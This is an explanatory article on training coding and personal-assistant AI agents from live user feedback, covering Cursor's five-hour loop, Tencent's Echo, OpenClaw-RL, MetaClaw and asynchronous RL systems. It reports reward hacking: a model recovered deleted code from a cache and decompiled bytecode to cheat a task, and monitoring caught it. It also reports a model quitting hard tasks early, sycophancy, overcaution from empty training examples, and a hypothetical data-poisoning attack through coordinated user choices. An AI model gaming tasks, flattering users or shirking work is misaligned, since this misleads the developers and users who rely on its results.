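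Monitoring can catch cheating in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which Cursor removed a feature from a program and had the model write it again. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format, and recovered a deleted function signature, the line that names a function and lists its inputs. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, turning a compiled program back into readable code, to reconstruct part of a third-party library. Cursor's automated monitoring tools detected both cases without any customer being involved.

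Developers can also discover before release that a model avoids work. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's AI company postponed its Grok 4.7 model by a few days, possibly because the reward had penalized long answers too heavily, so the model gave up early on hard tasks and didn't check its work carefully.

Live use can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate, because measures such as the editing rate come from real work. A five-hour cycle then lets developers fix them quickly. This helps most when the hack annoys users or changes a number that somebody is watching. Users are much less likely to report a wrong answer that pleases them, a problem OpenAI had on a large scale with GPT-4o in April 2025.

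### Objections from users

Many Hacker News commenters were impressed by the engineering but uneasy about using the model. One asked how a model that changes every five hours could stay consistent through a long coding session. Another compared working with it to debugging against a moving target. Programmers learn an assistant's weaknesses and write instructions to work around them, and an update can make those instructions useless without notice. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether Cursor lets each session finish on the checkpoint that started it.

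A related objection was that constant training ties the model to the editor's current design, so it may do worse if Cursor later changes its tools or standing instructions. Cassano's account gives this some support, since he says training teaches Composer to use Cursor's tools so thoroughly that it would know what to do even without a prompt. But frequent retraining makes it quicker to adapt the model to a new design, although users would have to work with the poorly adapted version until then.

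Commenters felt most strongly about the use of people's code. One warned that Cursor turned data sharing on by default and had automatically opted in older accounts. Another noted that people had extracted copyrighted code and API keys (passwords that programs use to reach online services) from language models trained on them. Learning from users' reactions makes a model more likely to produce the outputs they kept, which can contain private code, though it doesn't require the model to reproduce their files. Jackson and colleagues don't describe how Cursor removes secrets from the data. They say the company is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations and would train each version on that organization's own interactions.

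Another commenter asked whether attackers could use the loop to spread malicious software. A small group of accounts could keep choosing a malicious package for some unusual task until the model began recommending it to others. The danger is greater for rarer tasks. Ten attackers among a thousand users asking for help with a task supply one percent of the evidence, but ten among twelve supply most of it. A general coding benchmark is unlikely to include such a rare task, so the release gate might not catch the attack. No one in the discussion gave an example of such an attack on Cursor.

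### Composer 2, Grok and the change of owner

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026, building it on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, recorded a couple of weeks after the launch, Cassano said that Cursor was still training on live reactions and releasing a new version every few hours.

The evidence for later models is less direct. Cursor's article on Composer 2.5, which used the same Kimi model as its base, doesn't mention live training. It describes using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, and a way to correct a single mistake in a long rollout. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the trainer inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and calculates how the reminder would change the model's next choice. It then trains the model to make that choice without the reminder.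 A single reward for hundreds of actions gives little information about which one was wrong. This method addresses that problem, which live rewards also have.

Cursor then began training models with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX. Cursor reports that Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including people's interactions with code and software tools. Users' behaviour therefore still shaped the models, but training on a large stored dataset is different from repeatedly releasing a checkpoint and training on users' reactions to it. The newsletter handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, judged that the Composer line "appears to be dead", at least for the time being.

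SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, for $60 billion according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. That month, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) described further training on selected data, then fine-tuning on examples generated by Grok 4.5, and then reinforcement learning. The announcement also compared Grok 4.6 with competitors' models on a version of CursorBench, a test Cursor had used to decide on releases. None of this shows whether the five-hour loop was still running.

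On November 30, 2026, SpaceX renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor kept its agent harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Smith (2026) noted in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that Grok Build could run agents in parallel and that checking their work was becoming the biggest bottleneck. If people check each agent's work less closely, their reactions will be less reliable as rewards.

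### A slower loop at Tencent

Tencent has reported a related system for code completion. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on edits by users of the company's coding assistant, CodeBuddy. CodeBuddy had more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each made an average of 273 requests a day. That is about 2.7 million requests a day, less than one percent of Tab's traffic.

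Echo learns from the code that users end up with. When the assistant makes a suggestion, the system records the text before and after the cursor, then tracks what appears between them as the user accepts, changes or replaces the suggestion. Once the user moves to another file or edits the surrounding text, the system treats the resulting text as the correct answer. Another language model trims this to the next logical piece of code, and further checks remove errors, passwords and personal information.

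The model is then trained by supervised learning to produce the final code. This avoids much of Tab's need for fresh data, because code that a programmer wrote to replace a bad suggestion is useful whichever version of the model made the suggestion. Such code is also more informative than a rejection, which shows that something was wrong but not what the user wanted. The data still depends partly on the old model, because when users accept a suggestion, the old model's text stays in the final code.

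Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. Dong and colleagues were improving how they selected and cleaned the data throughout this period, so the increase doesn't show how much a continuous supply of new data contributed. Users outside the company accepted 37.55 percent of suggestions, compared with 25.01 percent for a model trained on conventional data. The share of all code that came from the assistant rose much less, from 36.05 to 40.58 percent.

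Dong and colleagues also found that their model became overcautious when trained on too many "empty" examples, in which the right response was to suggest nothing. With 50,000 training examples, the best mixture had one empty example for every ten with code, and larger datasets needed a smaller share of empty ones. They acknowledge that the code people leave behind is sometimes a quick compromise rather than the best solution. As the model improves, more of its remaining disagreements with users may come from such compromises, and training on them would make it worse.

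## OpenClaw-RL and MetaClaw: personal agents that learn from their own use

Cursor learns from thousands of programmers, so one person's unusual habits hardly affect what it learns. A personal agent may have only one user, whose replies are almost the only feedback it gets. OpenClaw-RL and MetaClaw, two research projects published in March 2026, train an agent on such feedback. Both work with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs commands on its owner's computer and takes messages through more than 20 chat services.

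OpenClaw-RL trains in the background and replaces the model's weights after each round of training. MetaClaw immediately adds new lessons to the prompt as written instructions, and changes the weights only when the user is away. Both are designed for live use, but their developers tested them on simulated users and invented office tasks, so the results don't show how real people would react.

### How a reply becomes training data

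Suppose a user asks the agent to correct a date in a project plan, and it overwrites the date without opening the file. The user replies, "No, check the file first."

The agent's answer came from a model on a server the user controls, and the server recorded the log-probability of every token. OpenClaw-RL classified the answer as a main-line turn, which it can train on. Agent programs also call their model for background tasks, such as summarizing a long conversation, and OpenClaw-RL excludes these "side" turns from training.

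While the agent responds to the reply, a second language model, the judge, uses that reply to score the agent's previous answer. The score is +1 if the answer was good, −1 if it was bad and 0 if the evidence is unclear. Wang and colleagues describe having the judge score each answer several times and taking the majority vote, but in most of the tests on cloud tasks it scored each answer only once.

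The judge is instructed to give an answer +1 if the user says thanks or moves on, or if a tool the agent called returns a result without an error. It should give −1 if the tool fails, or if the user repeats the request or asks for any change to the result. In the example, the overwritten date gets −1.

These rules can give a turn the wrong score. If a user asks for a two-page summary, gets a good one and then decides that one page would be better, the good summary gets −1. If the agent deletes the wrong file, the tool reports that the deletion succeeded and the agent gets +1. If the user complains later, the complaint counts against a later turn. The last answer in a conversation has no reply, so the judge can't distinguish a user who left satisfied from one who gave up.

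OpenClaw-RL then has to turn the score into an advantage. Training on a cluster usually does this by comparing several attempts at the same task, a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A single live attempt has nothing to be compared with, so OpenClaw-RL uses the score itself as the advantage for every token in the answer. The −1 in the example therefore lowers the probability of everything the agent wrote, including the parts that were fine.

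### Using the content of a correction

The reply "Check the file first" also shows what the agent should have done. OpenClaw-RL uses the judge to check whether that information would have helped with the original answer. If so, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Read the file before changing it." The system generates up to three candidate hints for each answer.

It then adds a hint to the original request and gives both to a copy of the same model. This copy, called the teacher, goes through the old answer rather than writing a new one. At each position, it calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the request and the hint. Training then moves the ordinary model, the student, towards these probabilities, a method called distillation. Here the only extra information the teacher has is the hint.

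In the example, the teacher would probably make the tokens that begin the edit less likely and those that begin a command to read the file more likely. The student learns to prefer reading the file even without the hint. Unlike the −1, this correction can leave the rest of the answer almost unchanged.

A bad hint can make the teacher assign high probability to tokens that the student would almost never produce, which leads to large and unstable updates. OpenClaw-RL chooses among the hints by comparing the student's four most likely tokens at each position with the teacher's. If the student's are "I", "The", "Done" and "Let" and the teacher's are "I", "Let", "First" and "The", the overlap at that position is 3. The system adds up the overlaps across the answer and picks the hint with the highest total. It can also choose a different hint at each position, which worked about as well with personal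 agents but tended to be less stable in larger training runs.

This selection rule favours mild hints. A hint with no effect would leave the two lists identical and get the highest possible overlap, so the method depends on the judge to reject useless hints first. Choosing by overlap still worked better than choosing at random, which was no better than using no hints. With a model of 32 billion weights, simulated users got what they wanted after an average of 12.5 sessions when the system chose hints by overlap, 16.1 when it chose them at random, and 15.8 when it used only the judge's scores, without hints.

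OpenClaw-RL also limits how far any one token can pull the student. For each of the student's four most likely tokens v, the advantage is

$$A_v = w_v \cdot \text{clip}\big(\log \pi_T(v) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(v),\; -C,\; C\big)$$

where π_T is the teacher's probability, π_old is the student's probability when it wrote the answer, and w_v is the student's probability rescaled so that the four add up to 1. For personal agents, C is 1.

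Suppose the student gave its four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the teacher gives the first token only 0.02, the difference in log-probability is about −3. Clipping raises this to −1, and multiplying by the weight of 0.4 gives an advantage of −0.4 instead of −1.2. If the teacher gives the third token 0.3, the difference is about 0.41, which is within the limit, and the advantage is about 0.08.

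These advantages go into a PPO-style formula with its own clipping of the importance ratio, between 0.8 and 1.28. The hybrid loss adds the two kinds of training together:

$$L = w_{\text{RL}}\,L_{\text{GRPO}} + w_{\text{OPD}}\,L_{\text{OPD}}$$

The first term comes from the judge's scores and the second (OPD, for on-policy distillation) from the hints. Both weights are 1 by default. An answer with a score but no hint contributes only to the first term, and one with a hint but a neutral score contributes only to the second. The system discards answers that have neither.

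The developers tested the clip on log-probabilities in a training cluster, on mathematics problems that the model solved with tools. Without the clip, answers kept getting longer until half of them hit the length limit, compared with a fifth when it was used. Comparing several likely tokens also reduced the number of sessions simulated users needed, from 31.0 when training considered only the token the student had written to 20.2 with the top two tokens and 10.3 with the top four. Considering the top 20 reduced it only slightly further, to 9.8.

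Once 16 samples have accumulated, the trainer updates the weights, sends them to the serving program and empties the buffer. The standard setup uses eight graphics processors: four for training, two for serving and two for the judge and teacher. That is a lot of hardware for one person's model of 4 billion weights. Wang and colleagues also offer a version that needs fewer processors because it trains only a LoRA adapter, which has about 0.8 percent as many weights as the model.

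OpenClaw-RL presents self-hosting as a way to keep conversations private, since no data has to leave the user's machines. It also warns users not to give the model sensitive personal information. That warning makes sense even with self-hosting, because a model on a private server can still memorize what it was trained on and repeat it to anyone else who uses it.

### Three simulated users and their homework

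The main test of personalization used Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, to simulate three users. A student used the agent to do homework, a teaching assistant used it to grade the work, and a teacher used it to write comments. The tasks came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. The agent ran on a model with 4 billion weights.

Each user had a preference that the opening message didn't mention. The student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, and rejected answers with bold type, numbered lists or boxed results. The teaching assistant rejected any grading shorter than 100 tokens. The teacher wanted friendly comments, which the test recognized by phrases such as "well done!". When an answer fell short, the user asked for a revision, and the reply became training data.

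The developers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first answer to satisfy the user three times in a row. They ran each condition five times and compared OpenClaw-RL with two memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee, which store information from past conversations and add the relevant parts to later prompts without changing the model's weights.

| Method | Sessions needed, one model shared by all three users | Sessions needed, separate model for each user |
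|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL, scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining scores with hints clearly helped in both settings. Learning from hints alone was slow, probably because only some replies contain a usable correction. But the advantage over memory systems almost disappeared when each user had a separate model, and a difference of 0.1 sessions across five runs is no evidence that one method is faster. For the student alone, both memory systems were faster, needing 13.4 and 15.6 sessions compared with 19.2 for OpenClaw-RL.

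The developers suggest that sharing helped because the three users' goals were related. A simpler explanation is that the shared model had more data. If the count is per user, the shared model had gone through about 31 sessions in total when each user had completed 10.3, roughly twice as many as a separate model needed. Its batches of 16 samples would also have filled faster. Memory systems gained little from sharing, since a note about one user's taste in homework doesn't help with another's grading.

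One set of weights could also serve the three users easily because they made different kinds of requests. The model could learn to write plainly when solving a problem and warmly when commenting on one. If two students made the same request but wanted opposite styles, training on both would pull the weights in opposite directions unless the prompt identified the user.

All three tests measured only surface features of the text. A grading comment could pass by being long, and a teacher's comment by including "excellent!". The session count didn't depend on whether the mathematics was right. In one published example, the original comment consisted of the correct answer, and the trained model replaced it with several paragraphs of praise and emoji. The teacher had asked for friendly comments, but a child would learn little from them about how hard the problem was or how good the work was.

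The student's preference is also a strange goal for a demonstration, because it amounts to hiding the use of AI from a teacher. The published instructions for the simulated student don't match this description, because they forbid it from asking the agent to conceal its help and have it ask for explanations instead. It isn't clear which version produced the results.

Earlier figures for the project still circulate. On a project page, Wang and colleagues reported that the combined method reached a personalization score of 0.76 after eight training steps and 0.81 after 16, compared with 0.25 and 0.23 for training on scores alone. The later experiments use a revised method and count sessions, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

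### Learning from the reply without a judge

The judge and its hints may not be necessary. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the user's next message directly to the teacher, in a method called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). Each token's advantage is its log probability with that message in the prompt minus its log probability without it. If a user asks for "YES or NO" and the model adds an explanation, the complaint "I said YES or NO only" lowers the probability of the extra words.

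SDPO also handles changes of subject better than a simple score. When a user asked for an email and then asked "What is 27\*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout, so the model learned almost nothing from the exchange. OpenClaw-RL's judge might have treated the same message as a sign that the user was satisfied and rewarded the whole email.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on stored logs of real conversations rather than on a live service. Training on 14,000 conversations selected for signs of feedback raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. With randomly selected conversations, the model reached only 50.7 percent, and its score on hard mathematics and programming questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Older OpenAI models had written the logged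 answers, and their token probabilities weren't available, so the trainer couldn't apply an importance ratio.

The personalization tests again used simulated users. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85 percent of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model quickly unlearned the old style. It also matched, and sometimes outperformed, a model that had the user's preferences in its prompt. OpenClaw-RL's main comparison did not include a model prompted this way, although a single instruction from its simulated student, "no bold type or numbered lists", might have made training unnecessary.

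### MetaClaw: instructions first, weights later

MetaClaw starts with written instructions. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MetaClaw*, describe an agent as having two parts, the weights θ and a library S of short texts called skills. For a task τ, it chooses its actions according to

$$a \sim \pi_\theta\big(\cdot \mid \tau,\ \text{Retrieve}(S, \tau)\big)$$

so the model receives the task along with the skills most relevant to it. A skill might tell the agent to make a backup before changing a file, explain how, and give an example of what to avoid.

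When enough tasks have failed, another language model reads the records and writes new skills. The skills take effect with the next task because adding text to a prompt requires no change to the weights. In one benchmark run, a rule about backups that the system wrote on the second simulated day still helped OpenAI's GPT-5.2 update a project board on the nineteenth.

The published prompt for the model that writes the skills includes up to six failed conversations, but only the last 600 characters of each one's context and the first 500 of the agent's response. A mistake near the end of a long response would be missing. The procedure adds skills to the library but has no step for removing bad or outdated ones. However, each skill is a text file, so the user can read it and delete it, which is impossible with a lesson stored in the weights.

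Weight training updates a LoRA adapter on a cloud service, so users don't need a local graphics processor, but their conversations leave their computer. The main experiment used Kimi K2.5, the model that Cursor used for Composer 2. It has a trillion weights, too many for most users to train at home. The example configuration in the project's code repository, aiming-lab's *MetaClaw* (2026), also sends conversations to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.2 serves as the judge. Weight training is off by default in that configuration.

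A scheduler decides when training may run. It looks for any of three signs that the user is away:

- The time falls within the user's sleeping hours, by default 11 p.m. to 7 a.m.
- Nobody has touched the keyboard or mouse for 30 minutes.
- The user's Google Calendar shows a meeting.

If the user comes back, the trainer saves its progress and continues during the next gap.

Updating the weights only at night is convenient, and it also means that a single version of the model handles all of the next day's interactions, so the data are on-policy when training begins that night. However, the weights can't reflect a lesson from the morning until the following day, so MetaClaw relies on skills until then.

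These signs show that a person is away from the computer, but they may still need the agent. OpenClaw takes messages from chat services, so someone in a meeting might ask it for a document from their phone. The agent might also be working on a long task overnight. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that detecting idle time depends on the user's settings and may not work everywhere.

### Which records MetaClaw can train on

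Adding a skill can make earlier records misleading. Suppose the agent fails a task because it didn't make a backup, and MetaClaw then writes a skill about backups. If MetaClaw later trained on the failed attempt, it would penalize the weights for a problem that the new skill had already fixed.

MetaClaw therefore stamps each record with the skill library version in use at the time. When the library moves from version 4 to version 5, the system deletes every record stamped 4 or lower from the training buffer. The stamp identifies the version of the skill library, not of the weights, so it does not measure staleness in the usual sense.

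Xia and colleagues describe this process inconsistently. They say that the buffer accumulates records from several versions of the library until an idle period, but their algorithm empties the buffer at every change of version, leaving only records from the current one. The aiming-lab repository also describes deletion at each change.

The difference affects how much the weights can learn. Suppose the agent succeeds at half its tasks and MetaClaw writes new skills after every five failures. The buffer would collect only about five successes before the system emptied it. That is enough for the repository's default batch of four, but a batch of 32 would never fill. Xia and colleagues expect weight training to lag behind skills by days or longer, because stable training needs enough records. The records would stay in the buffer that long only if the skill library didn't change for days, but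 by default the software writes new skills after each session.

The published algorithm also sends every failed task to the skill writer and only the rest to the training buffer, so the weights would be trained mainly on differences among successful attempts. Cursor had trouble with a similar gap when it left Composer's invalid tool calls out of training. MetaClaw at least turns failures into written instructions, but if the model doesn't follow an instruction, that failure also goes to the skill writer and training still doesn't penalize it.

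### Separating the effect of skills from the effect of weights

To test the system, Xia and colleagues wrote MetaClaw-Bench, a set of 934 questions spread over 44 simulated working days. Some are multiple-choice questions about office procedures. Others ask the agent to create or edit a file, which a program then checks. After each question, the agent is told whether it was right and, if not, often which rule it broke.

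The first part has 346 questions over 30 days and gets steadily harder. The second has 588 questions over 14 days and introduces five unstated rules one by one, such as a date format and a requirement to back up files. The results for Kimi K2.5 were:

| Measure | Original model | With skills | With skills and weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1, average score | 21.4% | 28.3% | 40.6% |
| Part 1, files fully correct | 2.0% | 2.0% | 16.5% |
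| Part 2, average score | 21.1% | 26.9% | 39.6% |
| Part 2, files fully correct | 18.2% | 33.8% | 51.9% |

The best-known result, the rise from 21.4 to 40.6 percent, comes from the first part alone. Skills contributed 6.9 points of that gain and weight training 12.3. Over all 934 questions, the average score rose from about 21 to 40 percent, with roughly a third of the gain from skills and the rest from weight training.

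This split depends on the order in which Xia and colleagues added the two methods. They didn't test weight training without skills, so the experiment can't show whether weight training alone would have achieved most of the gain. Skills might have improved the training data, or training might have taught the model the same rules the skills contained.

The file tasks suggest that each method solves a different problem. In one task, the agent had to add an entry with four fields to a log. The skills included instructions for writing the timestamp, but Kimi still left out one field. After training updated its weights, it included all four. A model given a rule may still fail to follow it along with every other requirement, and a file with one mistake fails the check. On the second part, where most failures came from breaking simple rules, skills alone nearly doubled the share of correct files.

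Weight training also had drawbacks. Kimi's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell slightly as it got better at editing files. On the last days of the first part, when the tasks were hardest, all versions did about equally badly.

In the second part, the fully trained version's success rate on file tasks rose from about 9 percent in the first four days to 100 percent on days 12 and 14. The benchmark has 11 file tasks a day, so the number of correct files rose from about one a day to 11. However, the tasks kept checking the same few rules, and Xia and colleagues say the size of the gains may not carry over to real work.

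Skills also helped GPT-5.2, a stronger model, less. They raised its score from 41.1 to 44.0 percent on the first part and from 44.9 to 49.1 percent on the second. The fully trained Kimi nearly matched GPT-5.2's score without skills on the first part, but not its score with them.

Xia and colleagues also tried skills alone on AutoResearchClaw, a program that turns a research idea into a finished paper in 23 stages. The share of stages that had to be repeated fell from 10.5 to 7.9 percent, and the program completed all 19 scored stages, up from 18. The comparison used one research topic, so it is stronger evidence that written lessons can help with a repeated task than that they carry over to a new one.

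Written lessons can also be used to change the weights. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a model play two simple text games without telling it the rules. After each set of games, the model wrote down what it had learned, and a teacher with those notes in its prompt trained a student without them. The student then played again and wrote better notes.

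Performance improved as the notes grew, then levelled off because long notes took up too much of the prompt. Moving the lessons into the weights raised performance above that level and made room in the prompt for new ones. By the third round, one model's answers were about 30 percent shorter than at the start. This is evidence for alternating between storing lessons in text and in weights, though neither game had the changing demands of a real user.

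### Downtime and testing

Both projects are meant to learn without interrupting the user. In a blog post, Wang, Chen and colleagues describe OpenClaw-RL's design as "zero blocking", but the server still has to load the new weights. They explain that the system stops submitting new samples while it saves a checkpoint, then continues automatically. They don't say what happens to a request that arrives while the server is loading the new weights.

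MetaClaw's developers are more open about the interruption, but their descriptions of its length differ. Xia and colleagues write that changing the weights "briefly interrupts inference", while aiming-lab writes in its repository that it "pauses the agent for several minutes". A pause of a few minutes hardly matters at three in the morning, but it would matter in the mode without a scheduler, where training starts as soon as a batch is full. With the default batch of four, a day with 40 usable answers could bring ten pauses. Xia and colleagues' claim of zero downtime for skills is more convincing, since a new skill only adds text to the next prompt.

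Neither project reports the longest wait for an answer during an update, the number of failed requests, or any other measure of the interruption. The experiments counted sessions and correct answers. OpenClaw-RL may well have shorter pauses, because its main test used a model hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K2.5 and ran training and serving on the same group of processors. Without timings, only the design supports the claim that users notice nothing.

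Neither published procedure includes a test of a new version before the user gets it. OpenClaw-RL sends the updated weights to the server, and MetaClaw swaps them in as soon as the training step ends. New skills also go straight into use. By contrast, Cursor has a release gate, and Ekko compares its live model with a slightly older one. A personal agent has too little traffic for a comparison like Ekko's, since one user can't provide a separate test group.

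It could still run a fixed set of past requests through each new version, along with some tasks unrelated to the user's preferences. MetaClaw's scheduler already finds hours when such a test would disturb nobody. Testing matters more here than in a large service, because there is no data from other users to dilute an unfair score or a misleading correction. In a batch of 16 samples, four misjudged replies are a quarter of the data for the next update. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model, and OpenClaw-RL also calls for stronger filtering of training data.

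## Changing the weights in the middle of an answer: PipelineRL and AReaL

When new weights reach a server, some answers are usually half written. The OpenClaw-RL and MetaClaw papers say little about what happens to them. In a training cluster, new weights can arrive every few minutes, so designers have had to decide how to handle unfinished answers. PipelineRL, developed mainly at the software company ServiceNow, and AReaL, from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, both load the new weights immediately, and the new version continues each answer from where the old one stopped. Engineers call this an in-flight weight update.

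PipelineRL and AReaL train models on practice problems inside a cluster, without users. Their developers therefore measured training speed and the final model's quality, but not how an answer reads when two versions of the model each generated part of it.

### Why waiting for the longest answer is slow

A processor has to read the model's weights from memory to produce one more token. It can use the same reading for many answers at once, so working on 100 answers takes little longer than working on one. Piché and colleagues measured this with a model of 7 billion weights on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. Output grew almost in proportion to the number of answers in progress, up to about 128. A processor with only 16 answers left therefore works at roughly an eighth of the speed it could reach with 128.

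Conventional training has this problem in every round, once the short answers are finished and only a few long ones remain. Adding processors helps less and less, because each one starts with fewer answers.

The usual remedy is to generate enough answers for several updates in one go. With batches of 1,024 answers and 32 updates per round, each round starts with 32,768 answers, or 256 for each of 128 processors. The processors stay busy for longer, but the last update in the round learns from data that is 31 updates old. Piché and colleagues write the trade-off as

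$$\frac{\Delta R}{\Delta t} = \frac{\Delta R}{\Delta S} \times \frac{\Delta S}{\Delta t}$$

where R is the reward, S the number of answers the trainer has processed and t the time. More updates per round raise the second factor, answers per hour, and eventually lower the first, the improvement from each answer.

### PipelineRL's two loops

PipelineRL gives some processors to generation and the rest to training, and the two groups run separate loops. The generation program, or actor, repeats four steps:

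1. It sends any finished answers to the trainer's queue.
2. It starts new problems until it again has a full set of answers in progress.
3. If the trainer has new weights, it pauses briefly to load them.
4. It generates the next token of every answer.

The trainer sends out its current weights, takes a batch of finished answers from the queue, makes one update and starts again.

Because new problems keep replacing finished ones, the processors generating answers always have a full load. Piché and colleagues calculated the resulting speedup for 128 processors, assuming that all answer lengths up to the maximum are equally common. With PipelineRL, 44 processors could generate almost as fast as all 128 did in conventional training, which left 84 free for training. The whole system was up to 1.57 times faster at the same maximum lag. The advantage would mostly disappear if all answers had the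 same length.

The drawback is that a long answer can contain tokens from several versions of the model. Version 7 may generate the opening, versions 8 to 11 the middle and version 12 the end, so the oldest version's tokens always come first. Piché and colleagues trace the idea of updating during a run to SEED RL, a 2019 system for video games in which different versions of the policy could choose different moves within one game.

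The maximum lag is

$$g_{\max} = \left\lceil \frac{t_{\text{gen}}}{t_{\text{train}}} \right\rceil$$

where t_gen is the time needed to generate the longest answer, t_train is the time for one training step, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the longest answer takes 300 seconds and a training step takes 40, the ratio is 7.5 and the maximum lag is 8. Doubling the trainer's speed shortens the step to 20 seconds and raises the maximum lag to 15. The formula leaves out time spent in the queue, which PipelineRL tries to keep short.

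Most answers are much fresher than that. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from the coding-agent company Cognition, gives a rough estimate of typical lag by dividing the number of answers in progress by the batch size. PipelineRL's main experiment had 48 generating processors with 64 answers each, or 3,072 in total, and a batch size of 1,024, which gives a lag of 3 updates. An answer ten times as long as the average would have a lag of about 30. The highest lags that Piché and colleagues observed were more than 50,000 answers, or about 49 updates.

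A single lag for the whole answer would exaggerate its age, since the last tokens may be fresh. To decide which answers to discard, *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* therefore counts in full each update made while an answer waits in the queue, but weights updates made during generation by how far the policy has drifted on the text written so far.

### Effective sample size

Lag counts updates, but some updates hardly change the model. A more direct measure is the effective sample size, which Piché and colleagues calculate from the importance ratios w of N samples:

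$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four fresh samples all have ratios of 1, so the result is 4² / (4 × 4) = 1, the highest possible value. If the ratios are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, they still add up to 4, but their squares add up to 5.5. The result is then 16 / (4 × 5.5), or 0.73, so the four samples are worth about as much as 2.9 fresh ones. With ratios of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the result falls to 0.29, and nearly all the information comes from one sample.

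The effective sample size shows how unevenly the trainer has to weight its samples, but it can miss a shift that affects all the weights equally. Four ratios of 0.2 also give an effective sample size of 1, even though the current policy has become much less likely to produce any of the four samples.

### The PipelineRL experiment

Piché and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 17,000 mathematics problems. They made 1,000 updates using 128 H100s, 48 for generating answers and 80 for training. PipelineRL reached the same rewards about twice as fast as conventional training with 32 updates per round. This was the strongest baseline they could use, because conventional training diverged at 64 updates per round.

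The gain came from producing answers faster. For the same number of answers processed, PipelineRL's reward was indistinguishable from that of conventional training with 8 or 16 updates per round, while conventional training with 32 eventually became slower and unstable. PipelineRL had a higher maximum lag than any of the conventional runs, but its effective sample size was similar to that of the run with 8 updates per round. This makes sense if only a small share of its tokens were very old.

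The factor of two is partly an estimate. Piché and colleagues made PipelineRL imitate a conventional system, rather than running a separate one, by holding answers back until enough had accumulated for a whole round and then shuffling them. They timed this on 16 generating and 16 training processors, and adjusted the results to estimate what an efficient conventional system could do with all 128. A real conventional system might have been faster or slower.

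The in-flight updates may have affected individual answers, but they didn't prevent the model from learning. The final model solved 81 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test, compared with 31.6 percent before training. A second run with batches of 4,096 answers reached 84.6 percent after 6.2 million answers. Open Reasoner Zero, an earlier project that started from the same model, had reached about 82 percent after 8.2 million.

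### AReaL's limit on running ahead

In AReaL, new weights interrupt every answer in progress. The generating processors load them, rebuild the KV cache and continue writing.

AReaL also limits how far generation may run ahead of training. Fu and colleagues allow a new answer to start only if

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_r - 1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta$$

where N_r is the number of answers generated so far, including the new one, B is the batch size, i is the current version and η is the maximum staleness. The brackets mean rounding down.

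Suppose batches contain 100 answers, the trainer holds version 7 and η is 2. The left side can be at most 9, so generation can continue up to answer 1,000. If the trainer takes answers in order, that answer belongs to the batch it will use when it holds version 9, two updates later. Answer 1,001 has to wait until version 8 exists. With a small η, one very long answer can stop others from starting, so Fu and colleagues recommend a larger η. They used 8 for mathematics and 4 for programming.

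### The decoupled objective

Ordinary PPO uses the policy that produced the data both as the denominator of the importance ratio and as the anchor that the new policy must stay close to. If the data are several versions old, the new policy must therefore stay close to a policy that is equally old.

In the earlier example, the token's probability rose from 0.2 under the old policy to 0.3 under the current one. Its ratio of 1.5 is above PPO's band before the update begins, so PPO can't raise the probability further but can lower it to 0.16. Old data therefore tend to pull the model back towards the old policy.

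Fu and colleagues avoid this with an existing variant called the decoupled objective, which uses three policies: π_behav produced the data, π_prox is the anchor, and π_θ is the policy in training. It averages

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\;\min\big(uA,\;\text{clip}(u,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad u = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

over the tokens, where A is the advantage as before. AReaL uses the model as it stands just before each training step as the anchor. In the example, the fraction in front is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, which corrects for the source of the data and stays fixed during the step. The ratio u starts at 1, so the token's probability can now move from 0.3 to anywhere between 0.24 and 0.36. The extra cost is that the trainer has to calculate every token's probability under the anchor when a batch arrives.

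The clipping matters because AReaL divides each batch into four parts and updates the weights after each one. If it made only one update per batch, u would always be 1 when the trainer calculated the gradient, and the clipping would never apply.

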